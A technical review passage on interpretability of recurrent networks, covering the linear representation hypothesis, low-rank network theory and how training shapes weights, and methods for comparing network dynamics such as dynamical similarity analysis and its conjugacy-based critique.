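Whether an onion contradicts the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates two claims that his group's earlier definition had combined. One is that features are one-dimensional. The other is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which has two parts:

- Composition as addition. The network represents several features together by adding their vectors.
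- Intensity as scaling. Making a feature's vector longer or shorter changes how strongly the feature is present, but not what it means.

Olah considers mathematical linearity the more important claim. He argues that most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions, but that if mathematical linearity fails, researchers would have to reconsider basic questions, such as how to think about weights.

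An onion satisfies the first part because its state is a sum of symbol vectors, but it fails the second because a smaller b vector means that b comes later, not that b is less strongly present. Even if "b is first" and "b is second" were treated as separate features, direction alone couldn't distinguish them, because in a pure onion they would point in the same direction.

Olah was responding to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which challenged the claim that features are one-dimensional. The paper calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, and dog breeds might never be active together. Days of the week arranged in a circle fit neither description, because the two coordinates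 of a point on a circle depend on each other.

Engels and colleagues found such circles in language models and tested whether the models use them. They asked the models questions such as "Which day comes two days after Monday?" At the word naming the day, they moved the state to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole state at that word.

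These circles are still linear in Olah's sense, and Engels and colleagues agree. The angle gives the day, and the distance from the centre can give the intensity. A recurrent network's ring attractor also stores an angle in a plane. Neither the circles nor the ring attractor is the same kind of counterexample as an onion representation.

A line attractor is harder to classify. Doubling the state's distance from zero turns a total of 2 into a total of 4, which could be the same feature at a higher intensity or a different value. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls features that store a number as a coordinate "value-coding" and suggests they may be an exception to mathematical linearity. In its example, scaling a feature that stores a cosine gives a different cosine, and possibly an invalid one. The paper also argues that linear superposition can explain much of the complicated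 geometry researchers have found, so a curved arrangement of states isn't enough to show that a network computes with a nonlinear code.

### The cost of allowing nonlinear codes

If features can have any form, they become too easy to find. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied interventions like the position test, but replaced the rotation with an arbitrary invertible map. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some such map makes the network appear to implement the algorithm. The proof doesn't establish whether training could find the map or whether the map would work on new inputs.

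Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that a flexible nonlinear map can often match an algorithm to a network that hasn't learned it. They tested language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With a nonlinear map, even models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm on 100% of the test interventions. With linear maps, only a fully trained model came close to that score. Sutter and colleagues conclude that an intervention can't identify a network's algorithm without some assumption about how the network encodes information.

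The onion intervention is much more restricted than these maps. For a 64-unit network, it has 2,176 learned parameters, close to the 2,016 free parameters of a 64-dimensional rotation. It can also fail, and usually did in the 64-unit networks without feedback. In the large networks it fits almost everything, so its success there is weak evidence for any particular code. Fitting it to networks trained on other tasks with ordered lists would be a better test of whether onions are common.

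*Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) gives another example of less linear codes, in networks trained with a penalty for resembling ordinary solutions. On context-dependent integration, a penalized network oscillated instead of moving along a line of slow points, and linear estimates of the irrelevant input were often wrong. On the three-bit flip-flop, penalized networks held their bits without fixed-point attractors.

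These networks show that a recurrent network can do such tasks with a less linear code, but they use that code largely because of the penalty applied in training. The penalty increases when a linear map can predict an ordinary network's activity from the new network's activity. Ordinary networks encode the inputs linearly, so doing the same in the new network makes this prediction easier and increases the penalty. None of the 40 networks trained on context-dependent integration without the penalty learned this kind of solution.

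Smith raises a different objection to the strong hypothesis, and this objection applies to onions as much as to directions. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he argues that a system can have knowledge without representing it explicitly. A chess program might move its knights correctly because of many interacting circuits and heuristics, with no feature that represents the rule. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident that the strong hypothesis is wrong, and that the hypothesis had since become much less widespread.

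The one-unit flip-flop is a simple example of tacit knowledge. Its state stores the bit, but the recurrent weight and the shape of tanh determine the threshold that a pulse must exceed to flip it. A complete account of what the state encodes would therefore leave out the threshold.

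## How do the weights produce the dynamics?

In the one-unit flip-flop, the threshold for flipping the bit comes from a single recurrent weight. In a larger network, a list of fixed points describes the behaviour but doesn't show which features of the weights produce it. The theory of low-rank networks gives an exact answer for one class of networks, and later work has tried to extend it to ordinary trained ones.

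### A network of rank one

The simplest low-rank network has the recurrent weights

$$J_{ij} = \frac{m_i n_j}{N}$$

where each of the $N$ units has one number $m_i$ and one number $n_i$. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic introduced low-rank networks as a class in 2018, and the derivation here follows Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*. Let $x_i$ be the total input to unit $i$ and $\phi(x_i) = \tanh(x_i)$ its activity, and measure time in units of the network's time constant. Then

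$$\dot x_i = -x_i + m_i \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j\,\phi(x_j)\right]$$

The bracket contains one number, which is the same for every unit. The vector $n$ determines how the network summarises its own activity, and $m$ is the pattern that it sends back. Any part of the state that doesn't lie along $m$ gets no recurrent input and decays. The state therefore settles onto $x_i = \kappa m_i$, with

$$\dot\kappa = -\kappa + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j\,\phi(m_j\kappa)$$

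This is exact for any $m$ and $n$. To see what it does, suppose that the pairs $(m_j, n_j)$ come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, in which $m$ has variance 1 and the covariance of $m$ and $n$ is $\sigma$. In a large network, the sum approaches the average of $n\,\phi(m\kappa)$. We can write $n$ as $\sigma m$ plus a part independent of $m$, which averages to zero. Integration by parts then gives $\langle m\,\phi(m\kappa)\rangle = \kappa\,\langle\phi'(m\kappa)\rangle$, so

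$$\dot\kappa = \kappa\left(-1 + \sigma\,\langle\phi'(m\kappa)\rangle\right)$$

The factor $\langle\phi'\rangle$, or gain, is the average slope of tanh across the units. It equals 1 at $\kappa = 0$ and falls towards 0 as the units saturate. The state $\kappa = 0$ is always a fixed point. At any other fixed point, $\sigma\langle\phi'\rangle = 1$, which is possible only if $\sigma$ exceeds 1.

With $\sigma = 2$, the gain must be ½, which happens at $\kappa \approx \pm 1.34$. Small displacements from 0 grow at a rate of 1, while those from the other two points shrink at a rate of about 0.7. The network therefore has two attractors with a boundary between them, like the one-unit flip-flop, with $\sigma$ in place of the single recurrent weight.

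We can't see this in any individual weight. The weight between two different units is zero on average, and the memory depends on the covariance between $m$ and $n$, meaning that a unit with a large $m$ tends to have a large $n$. Shuffling the entries of $n$ among the units only rearranges the matrix's $N^2$ values, but it removes the covariance and therefore the memory.

### How inputs change the gain

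A constant input adds a second pattern to the state, so $x_i = \kappa m_i + v I_i$, where $v$ is the input's strength. If $I$ correlates with $n$, the input pushes $\kappa$ up or down. Near $\kappa = 0$, $n$ is the left eigenvector of the dynamics and $m$ is the right eigenvector, so $n$ is the selection vector of the context-dependent networks described earlier.

An input that correlates with neither vector doesn't push $\kappa$ in either direction, but it still moves units onto flatter parts of tanh. If the entries of $I$ have variance 1, the inputs to the units have variance $\kappa^2 + v^2$, which must be about 1.79 at the attractors for $\sigma = 2$. An input with $v = 1$ therefore moves the attractors from $\pm 1.34$ to $\pm 0.89$. Once $v$ exceeds 1.34, only the fixed point at $\kappa = 0$ is left, and the network can no longer store a bit. A context signal can switch a mechanism on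 or off through the same effect.

### Higher ranks and several populations

The weight matrix of a rank-$R$ network is the sum of $R$ such products, and $R$ variables $\kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_R$ describe the network's recurrent dynamics. Each independent input pattern adds one dimension to the activity. The nonzero eigenvalues of the weight matrix are the eigenvalues of a much smaller $R \times R$ matrix of overlaps between the $m$ and $n$ vectors.

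Beiran and colleagues worked out what these eigenvalues do when all the units come from a single Gaussian distribution with mean zero:

- A real eigenvalue above 1 creates a pair of fixed points, but only the pair that belongs to the largest eigenvalue is stable. With eigenvalues of 2 and 1.5, for example, a displacement from the second pair towards the first grows at a rate of $2/1.5 - 1 = 0.33$.
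- A complex pair $\sigma \pm i\omega$ with $\sigma$ above 1 creates a limit cycle, which turns at $\omega/\sigma$ radians per time constant. It is stable if no other eigenvalue has a larger real part.
- Two equal real eigenvalues above 1, with independent eigenvectors, create a ring attractor. In simulations with 1,000 units, random variation in the weights broke the ring into a slow manifold that usually had two stable fixed points.

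Such a network can have at most two stable fixed points, however high its rank, and a two-bit flip-flop needs four.

Adding a second kind of unit removes this limit. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) describes each unit as a point in a space whose axes are input and output weights, and a population as a cluster of these points.

Take a rank-one network whose units divide equally between two populations. In population A, $m$ has standard deviation 5 and its covariance with $n$ is −4. In population B, the standard deviation is 1 and the covariance is 5. If $G(s)$ is the average slope of tanh for inputs with standard deviation $s$, the dynamics are

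$$\dot\kappa = \kappa\left[-1 - 2\,G(5\kappa) + 2.5\,G(\kappa)\right]$$

Near $\kappa = 0$ both gains are 1, the bracket is −0.5, and the state returns to 0. At $\kappa = 1$, population A is mostly saturated, with a gain of 0.16, while B still has a gain of 0.61. The bracket is then 0.2, so $\kappa$ grows. By $\kappa = 1.5$, B has saturated enough to make the bracket negative again. The network has three attractors, at 0 and about ±1.36, with basin boundaries near ±0.14, although its rank is still one.

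Beiran and colleagues prove that with enough populations, a rank-$R$ network can approximate any $R$-dimensional dynamical system over a finite region. The theorem doesn't give the number of populations needed, which could be large. It shows that rank limits how many variables interact, while the populations determine how.

### Why training changes the weights by low-rank matrices

Ordinary training doesn't restrict the rank of the weights. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) trained tanh networks of 256 units on a two-channel flip-flop, a context-dependent decision, and a comparison of two pulses separated by a delay. They wrote the final weights as $W = W_0 + \Delta W$, where $W_0$ is the random starting matrix and $\Delta W$ is the change made by training.

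When the recurrent weights started at zero, the networks worked almost perfectly with only the 2, 4 and 6 largest components of $\Delta W$ on the three tasks respectively. When they started from random weights of various strengths, they needed between 2 and 10 components to bring the error below 5% of its initial value.

The form of the gradient suggests why. The gradient for the recurrent weights is a sum over time steps of outer products between an error signal and the network's activity. If the errors and the activity each stay within a few dimensions, the gradient has low rank.

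Schuessler and colleagues made this precise for a linear network that receives a constant input through a vector $m$ and must reach a target $\hat z$ through a readout vector $w$. (This $m$ is an input vector, not part of the recurrent weights.) Only the recurrent weights change. Starting from zero, the first update is proportional to

$$\hat z\, w m^\top$$

which has rank one and connects the input pattern directly to the readout pattern. Later updates contain only combinations of the same two vectors, so the rank never exceeds two, and the second component stays small.

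The random starting weights $W_0$ still affect both learning speed and the trained network's performance. If their strength is $g$, the theory predicts to first order that training time is multiplied by $(1 - g^2)^2$, which is 0.41 for $g = 0.6$. The nonlinear networks also learned faster as $g$ increased, until $g$ became so large that their activity was chaotic. Shuffling the entries of $W_0$ after training while keeping the learned change $\Delta W$ severely damaged performance, except when $W_0$ was very weak. We therefore can't discard $W_0$ and treat $\Delta W$ as a complete low-rank network.

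*A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares a recurrent network with a deep network that has separate weights at every step. When only the final output is trained and the training signal is weak relative to the scale of the weights, the two learn the same representations. When the signal's relative strength passes a threshold, the recurrent network's states at different times become correlated, and one eigenvalue of its weight matrix separates from the rest. The paper demonstrates this in linear networks of 2,048 units.

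A strong enough rank-one addition to a random matrix would also produce a single outlying eigenvalue, so this fits the earlier experiments. But Bauer and colleagues average over the weights and don't derive the rank of $\Delta W$. Their theory also links small initial weights to stronger learning of task structure. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a similar tendency in wide networks generally, which often learn a task's components one after another when they start from very small weights.

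### Fitting a low-rank network to a trained one

Since the trained matrix $W_0 + \Delta W$ has full rank, the equation for $\kappa$ doesn't apply to it directly. In *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022) train a separate low-rank network to reproduce the activity of every unit in the original. They can then use the theory to analyse the low-rank network's weights.

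Valente and colleagues first tried this on 512-unit networks that were already low-rank, so they could compare the recovered weights with the true ones. The copies reproduced the activity well, but the correlation between their weights and the originals was only 0.39 to 0.57 across four tasks. Much of the difference lay in parts of the $n$ vectors perpendicular to the $m$ vectors and the inputs. In the Gaussian theory, these parts have no effect on the dynamics. Removing them raised the correlation to at least 0.93 on three tasks, but only to 0.63 on a delayed match-to-sample task.

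They then applied the method to full-rank networks. For a context-dependent decision, a rank-one copy reproduced the original network's trajectories and performed the task when connected to the original readout. When the original weight matrix was instead truncated to its largest components, it had to keep rank four or five for similar accuracy, and far more with some training settings. For delayed match-to-sample, a rank-two copy was enough.

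The rank-one copy could fit well and still use a different mechanism, so Valente and colleagues used it to predict the effects of an intervention. Clustering the copy's units by their weights revealed two populations that responded strongly to the context inputs. Each context lowered the gain of one population relative to the other, and silencing either population impaired the copy in only one context. Silencing the corresponding units in the full-rank network had the same effect, although those populations weren't visible in its own weights. This is much stronger evidence that the two networks share a mechanism than matching trajectories would be.

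The same method was used to fit rank-one models to recordings from two monkeys performing a context-dependent task. The models explained 66% and 57% of the variance in conditions left out of the fit. The mechanism is less certain here because the fit assumed that the recorded area generates the choice itself from inputs of a specified form, and nobody silenced the corresponding neurons.

Knowing a network's dynamics exactly may not be enough to determine its weights. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) analyse a linear rank-one network with four trainable vectors, one for the input, one for the readout and two whose outer product forms the recurrent matrix. Its output depends on only four overlaps between these vectors, but how it learns also depends on six other quantities, including the vectors' lengths.

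Ger and Barak built two networks with the same four overlaps and different values of the other six. The networks' outputs matched even when the researchers added noise to the input. Once they trained both networks on the same task, the outputs diverged, and only one network's error plateaued for a long time. Further training can thus reveal differences in weights that were not visible in the output. A researcher with access to every unit might see some of these differences earlier, because the length of the hidden state depends on three of the six quantities.

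### Which parts of a full-rank matrix matter?

Truncating a weight matrix keeps its largest components, but a large component may have no effect on the states the network visits. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, looked for the components that affect those states. They trained 20 networks of 100 units on context-dependent integration and another 20 on generating sine waves. Fewer than ten dimensions captured over 95% of the variance in activity, but an example integration network needed its 88 largest weight components to work properly, and an example sine wave network needed its 86 largest.

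Adding components in order of size also made performance jump up and down. In one network, going from 60 to 61 components caused errors on trials that should have ended in one of the two choices. The extra component changed the recurrent dynamics only slightly near the start of the trial, but this sent the state to the wrong endpoint.

Krause and colleagues therefore ranked directions by their effect on the dynamics. At a state with activity $r$, they removed a direction $a$ from the output of the weight matrix:

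$$\hat W = W - a\,a^\top W$$

They then measured how much this changed the next state. The direction with the largest effect is the local operative dimension. They repeated this at more than 100 states along the network's average trajectories and combined the results into a ranked list for the whole network.

Keeping only 15 of these directions was enough for context-dependent integration, and keeping 29 was enough for sine waves. A parallel analysis of the directions that the weights read from gave 27 and 41. As for the 88 and 86 components, "enough" means an error of at most four times that of the full network.

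Part of this result follows from the definition. The change in the next state is proportional to $|a^\top W r|$, which is largest when $a$ points along the recurrent input $Wr$. The operative dimensions are therefore the main directions of the recurrent input over the sampled states. A network whose activity has few dimensions will tend to have few operative dimensions. Krause and colleagues also noted this link, and found that networks producing more sine waves at once needed more dimensions. The success of the reduced networks is still informative, because small errors in the recurrent input could have built up over a trial.

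Directions that the method found from trials in one context worked poorly in the other, but directions found from trials with one choice worked comparatively well for the other choice. This agrees with the earlier fixed-point account, in which each context has its own line of slow points and both choices lie along it. Krause and colleagues found no such division between contexts when they examined the weights directly.

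The reduced matrix is reliable only near the sampled states. Sampling states at random instead of from the trajectories gave much worse performance with the same number of directions. Operative dimensions may therefore leave out weights that the network needs only after an unusual input.

### When low-rank weights suppress activity

It is tempting to assume that a few dominant weight components must produce activity along a few dominant directions. Wan and Rosenbaum (2025), in *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*, give a counterexample with the linear network

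$$\dot z = -z + Wz + x, \qquad W = c\,uu^\top + \text{a weak random matrix}$$

where $u$ has length 1 and $c = -10$. Ignoring the random part, a constant input along $u$ produces a response of $1/(1 - c) = 1/11$ of its size, because the recurrent input cancels most of it. An input perpendicular to $u$ produces a response of full size. In their simulation, the response to a random pattern was more than 11 times as large as the response to $u$. With noise in every direction, the activity was high-dimensional, and its variance along $u$ was over 132 times smaller than along a random direction.

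The dominant component of this network's weights appears in its smallest pattern of activity rather than its largest ones. But this effect depends on the sign and arrangement of the weights. With $c = 0.9$, the same formula gives a tenfold amplification along $u$, and when $c$ exceeds 1 the resting state becomes unstable, as in the rank-one memory. Wan and Rosenbaum's analysis requires a strong low-rank component and a stable resting state, and they note that networks with a weaker low-rank component don't necessarily show suppression. Activity can also remain low-dimensional if the directions that the component reads from are nearly perpendicular to those it writes to.

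The equations for $\kappa$ are consistent with this result, because they limit activity to $R$ dimensions plus one for each independent input. Noise that reaches every unit separately can spread activity across the whole state space. The low-rank component still explains the network's behaviour along $u$, but it doesn't guarantee that a few variables capture most of the activity.

### Tasks that need many dimensions

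Most of the tasks above require a network to remember one or two quantities, which favours low-rank explanations. Valente and colleagues also tried a task in which a network receives a series of 1s and −1s and must report the one that came $K$ places from the end. They expected the rank to be at least $K$, because the network has to remember at least $K$ bits, and the rank their method identified increased roughly linearly with $K$. One variable can in principle hold several bits, as the base-4 code does, so $K$ isn't a strict lower bound. But it is reasonable to expect a rank of at least $K$ in networks that keep each bit in a separate direction.

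Some memory mechanisms that keep activity low also need high-rank weight matrices. In the amplifying chains that Qian and Pehlevan obtained by penalizing activity, an item passes from one direction to the next. A simple chain of $K$ stages has $K - 1$ links and a weight matrix of rank $K - 1$, so discarding all but a few components would break most of the links. Dräger's copying network also has many leading directions, 64 among its 72 units, so a reduced model with 64 interacting variables would be only slightly smaller than the network itself.

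## How can the dynamics of two networks be compared?

When Valente and colleagues fitted a low-rank copy to a trained network, its matching trajectories weren't enough to show that the two networks shared a mechanism. The one-number network $h \to \lambda h + x$ shows why. Each of these three versions starts at 0:

| $\lambda$ | Inputs | States | Next two states without input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
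| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.5, 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 4.5, 6.75 |

The first network adds up its inputs, the second lets them decay and the third amplifies them. They follow the same path because the inputs compensate for the differences in $\lambda$. Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024) point out in *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* that this is possible in any linear network, since the average path depends only on the sum of the recurrent and input contributions.

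A small disturbance shows the difference between the networks. Adding 0.1 to the first state changes the third state by 0.1 in the first network, 0.025 in the second network and 0.225 in the third network.

### Measures of shape

The most common measures compare the states that two networks visit at matching moments:

- SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) keeps each network's largest principal components. It then finds pairs of directions, one in each network, along which the activity correlates best, and averages the correlations.
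- CKA (centered kernel alignment) tabulates how similar each network's states are to one another, then measures how well the two tables agree.
- Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one network's states to bring them as close as possible to the other's, and measures the distance that remains.

If we shuffled the time steps of both recordings in the same way, none of the three scores would change. These measures therefore don't depend on which state leads to which, and we can't use them to distinguish the three networks in the table.

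They can also separate networks that work the same way. Two flip-flop networks may both store their bits in eight attractors, but one may arrange them in a neat cube and the other in a badly distorted one.

### Conjugacy as a criterion

Dynamical systems theory has a definition of sameness that ignores such distortions. Two systems with updates $f$ and $g$ are topologically conjugate if some invertible map $h$, continuous in both directions, satisfies

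$$h \circ f = g \circ h$$

Here $h$ is a relabelling of states, not a hidden state. The equation means that updating a state with $f$ and then relabelling it gives the same result as relabelling it and then updating it with $g$. For example, $f(s) = 0.5s$ and $g(s) = 0.5s + 1$ are conjugate through $h(s) = s + 2$. Starting from 4, updating with $f$ gives 2, which is relabelled as 4. Relabelling 4 first gives 6, which $g$ also updates to 4.

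A conjugacy between two networks matches fixed points with fixed points, cycles with cycles of the same length, and basins with basins. If the networks take inputs, the same conjugacy has to work for every input.

This criterion can match systems that decay at different rates. The relabelling $h(s) = s^3$ turns $s \to 0.5s$ into $s \to 0.125s$, so the two are conjugate even though the second decays three times as fast. If we also require $h$ and its inverse to be differentiable, the Jacobians at matching fixed points must have the same eigenvalues, so these two systems no longer match.

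Conjugacy is also stricter than many tasks require. A perfect line attractor isn't conjugate to a slightly leaky one, even if the leak makes no practical difference to the task. Two networks can't be conjugate over the whole state space if one has an extra attractor, even if it never visits that attractor during the task.

Finding $h$ for two large networks is difficult, because it could be almost any function. Researchers can check part of the match by comparing graphs of fixed points, which the next section covers, or they can compare linear approximations of the two systems.

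### Dynamical similarity analysis, step by step

*Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) uses the second approach, with a method called dynamical similarity analysis (DSA). DSA needs only recordings of activity, so it also works on brains.

1. Record each network's states at evenly spaced times.
2. Stack each state with delayed copies of itself, to give $(h_t, h_{t-\tau}, \dots, h_{t-p\tau})$.
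3. Reduce the stacked vectors to $r$ dimensions, with the same $r$ for both networks.
4. For each network, fit the matrix $A$ that best predicts the next reduced vector from the current one.
5. Find the change of coordinates that makes the two matrices most alike, and measure the difference that remains.

The delayed copies supply information that a single reading lacks. If we record only the height of a sine wave, a height of 0 could belong to a rising or a falling wave, and the previous height tells us which. It also makes the rule linear, because a sine wave that advances by an angle $\omega$ at each step satisfies

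$$s_{t+1} = 2\cos(\omega)\,s_t - s_{t-1}$$

More complicated dynamics need more delays. The justification is the Koopman theorem mentioned earlier, by which nonlinear dynamics become linear when described using enough functions of the state.

The last step computes

$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C}\, \|A_x - C A_y C^{-1}\|_F$$

where $C$ must be orthogonal, meaning a rotation or reflection, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Procrustes distance applies $C$ to the states once. Here $C$ appears twice because $A_y$ turns one state into another, and both need to change coordinates. Ostrow and colleagues also use an angular version, which runs from 0 to $\pi$.

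Restricting $C$ to orthogonal matrices makes the result a proper distance, which is useful for clustering networks. It obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two systems is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Ostrow and colleagues note that $C$ could be any invertible matrix if one only wants to identify conjugacy.

### The original tests

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks of 50 units on the three-bit flip-flop, using four architectures and two activation functions. Procrustes distance grouped the networks by architecture. Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) gave distances close to zero, and a classifier using those distances predicted the architecture or activation function little better than chance. Ostrow and colleagues consider DSA's result correct because earlier fixed-point analysis had found the same arrangement of eight attractors in such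 networks.

A measure that always returned zero would also pass that test, so the next one matters more. It used three noisy systems, one with two attractors, one with a line attractor and one with a single attractor, with inputs tuned to give all three the same average trajectories. DSA separated them almost perfectly, while Procrustes distance on the averages couldn't. The noise was essential because without it DSA would have had only the shared trajectories to fit, as in the table of one-number networks.

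Two more tests used a designed ring attractor. In the first, changing the width of its bump of activity bent the ring into more dimensions, but the DSA distance from the original stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. In the second, Ostrow and colleagues gradually joined the ends of a line attractor to form a ring. The distance stayed near zero until the ring was about 90% complete, then jumped almost to $\pi/2$. The topology changes only when the ring closes, and they attribute the early jump to noise.

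### Tracking compositional learning

In *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) tested whether DSA can track how networks' dynamics change as they learn. They relied on Driscoll and colleagues' finding that networks reuse pieces of dynamics from simpler tasks. For example, in one task a network reports the stronger of two stimuli after a delay, and in another it reports the weaker one. A compound task combines such rules.

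Guilhot and colleagues trained 72 networks for each condition and compared only networks with the same hyperparameters. The reference networks learned the compound task directly. Others first trained on some or all of its three subtasks, and in most of these groups only the input weights could change afterwards. The researchers expected untrained networks to differ most from the reference networks, partly pretrained networks to differ less, and fully pretrained networks to differ least. DSA gave this order, but CKA and Procrustes distance didn't.

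DSA was also the only measure to show the expected relationship between dynamics and performance, in which pairs of networks with more similar dynamics had more similar accuracy. The relationship explained only 12% of the variance, but accuracy is a crude measure of computation because two networks can be equally accurate for different reasons.

DSA distinguished networks that shared none, some or all of their training tasks, but among networks that shared some, a larger overlap didn't give a smaller distance. These results don't support using DSA to measure finer degrees of similarity. In a separate test on simulated attractors, DSA was the least affected by noise of the methods compared, but its values for matching systems were the furthest from zero.

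Guilhot and colleagues then applied DSA to Mamba, a state-space model. The dynamics of most trained models resembled those of untrained ones, so they suggest that Mamba learns these tasks mainly in the layers that read its state. This is plausible for simple tasks, but DSA could also have missed what training changed. Guilhot and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

*Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) used DSA to map the differences between networks trained on an algorithmic task, arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. Such a map is useful for choosing which networks to examine more closely, provided the distances reflect real differences in the networks' dynamics.

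### When the distance misleads

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) argue in *Beyond DSA* that the DSA distance can be small between systems that perform different computations and large between systems that perform the same one. In their view, DSA searches over the wrong set of alignments, the orthogonal matrices. If two systems are conjugate, the relabelling of states that relates them determines how measurements of one translate into measurements of the other. The matrix for this translation is often not orthogonal, and many orthogonal matrices don't correspond to any relabelling.

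A small example shows how the distance can be too large. Take the matrices

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & -0.4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

They describe the same system in different coordinates, because

$$B = PAP^{-1} \quad\text{with}\quad P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$A$ and $B$ each have one mode that is multiplied by 0.9 at each step and another that is multiplied by 0.5. The two modes are perpendicular in $A$ and 45 degrees apart in $B$.

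An orthogonal change of coordinates preserves the Frobenius norm, which is $\sqrt{1.06} \approx 1.03$ for $A$ and $\sqrt{1.22} \approx 1.10$ for $B$. No orthogonal alignment can therefore bring the distance between them to zero, and the best one leaves about 0.31. The matrix with 0.9 and 0.2 on its diagonal is only 0.30 from $A$, although its second mode decays more than twice as fast as $A$'s. By this measure, a different system is slightly closer to $A$ than $B$ is, even though $B$ is $A$ in other coordinates.

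The full method can avoid this error because Ostrow and colleagues fit their matrices in whitened coordinates, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Suppose two systems differ only by an invertible linear map, their recordings visit corresponding states, and the fit keeps every dimension. Whitening then leaves only a rotation or reflection between them, so DSA can reach zero. Whitening doesn't generally undo a nonlinear relabelling, and it doesn't help if the two recordings cover different parts of state space.

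Glaz (2024), in *Efficient pseudometrics for data-driven comparisons of nonlinear dynamical systems*, had already noted that orthogonal alignment doesn't guarantee a distance of zero for conjugate systems. He proposes comparing systems in the coordinates of their Koopman eigenfunctions, which are functions of the state that each step multiplies by an eigenvalue. In these coordinates, $A$ and $B$ both become the diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.5, so the difference between them disappears. The approach assumes that the fitted matrices can be diagonalised and that their eigenvalues approximate those of the true systems.

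Godara and colleagues demonstrate the opposite error with two systems whose states are endless sequences of symbols, each paired with a binary label. Each update shifts the sequence by one place and leaves the label unchanged. One system has two symbols and the other has three. A state is a fixed point only if its sequence repeats one symbol forever, and it can have either label, so the first system has four fixed points and the second has six. Because these counts differ, the systems can't be conjugate, yet a complex-valued counterpart of an orthogonal matrix aligns their exact Koopman operators perfectly.

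More data or more delays wouldn't remove this problem, because it exists even for the exact operators. The example proves that two systems can have a DSA distance of zero without being conjugate. But its systems are chaotic and have infinitely long sequences as states, so it doesn't show how often DSA fails to distinguish trained networks that aren't conjugate.

### Searching over relabellings

Godara and colleagues' alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), considers only alignments that come from a relabelling. The analyst chooses a family of candidate relabellings $h_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for one or more adjustable numbers. For each candidate, CSA finds the matrix $P_\theta$ that best translates measurements of the first system into measurements of the relabelled states. If $F$ and $G$ are the matrices fitted to the two systems, the score is

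$$\min_\theta \frac{\|P_\theta F - G P_\theta\|_F}{\|P_\theta\|_F}$$

The numerator is zero when updating and then translating gives the same result as translating and then updating, as in the definition of conjugacy. $P_\theta$ doesn't need to be orthogonal or even square.

They tested CSA on the logistic map, $s \to ks(1-s)$, at ten values of $k$ from 2, where it settles to one fixed point, to 4, where it is chaotic. They computed the distances between all ten systems, then relabelled one side of each comparison with

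$$h_\theta(s) = s + \theta\sin(\pi s)$$

and computed the distances again. A measure that ignores relabelling should give the same pattern both times. As $\theta$ increased to 0.3, the correlation between the two sets of distances fell below 0.5 for DSA and stayed close to 1 for CSA. CSA also recovered the value of $\theta$ well.

A second test kept the systems the same but measured one side with sines and cosines and the other with polynomials. The correlation was 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA. These tests check whether each method's distances stay consistent when the description changes, but not whether the original distances were right.

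A third test used delayed copies, as DSA normally does, on a simple system that contracts to one point. CSA's distance between the system and its relabelled version never exceeded about 0.08, while DSA's rose to between 0.5 and 0.8, after scaling for the number of dimensions. But this test's formulas project the data onto its main directions without whitening, so the original version of DSA might have done better.

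CSA had a large advantage in every test because its family of candidates contained the true relabelling, so it only had to find one or two numbers. In the test with delayed copies, it also used the systems' known equations. Godara and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the tests to isolate a mathematical problem and that CSA isn't yet an automatic method.

Nobody knows in advance which family of maps between their states is suitable for two networks with hundreds of units. One suggestion is to use flexible families, such as invertible neural networks, but a flexible map fitted to limited data might match networks that work differently, as in Sutter and colleagues' experiments on nonlinear codes. Testing the fitted map on new states and inputs would guard against this.

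DSA recognised the deformed ring and separated the three noisy systems, and the critique doesn't overturn those results. But it does mean that a DSA distance is hard to interpret by itself. Researchers can calibrate the distance by running the same procedure on pairs of systems they know to be conjugate and pairs they know to be different.

### Separating input from recurrence

DSA fits one matrix to activity that both recurrence and input have shaped. InputDSA, which the Kempner Institute's *InputDSA* presents as a way of separating the two before comparing them, fits

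$$v_{t+1} = A v_t + B x_t$$

where $v$ is the network's state and $x$ is the recorded input. For the first two networks in the opening table, this recovers $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, even though the states are identical.

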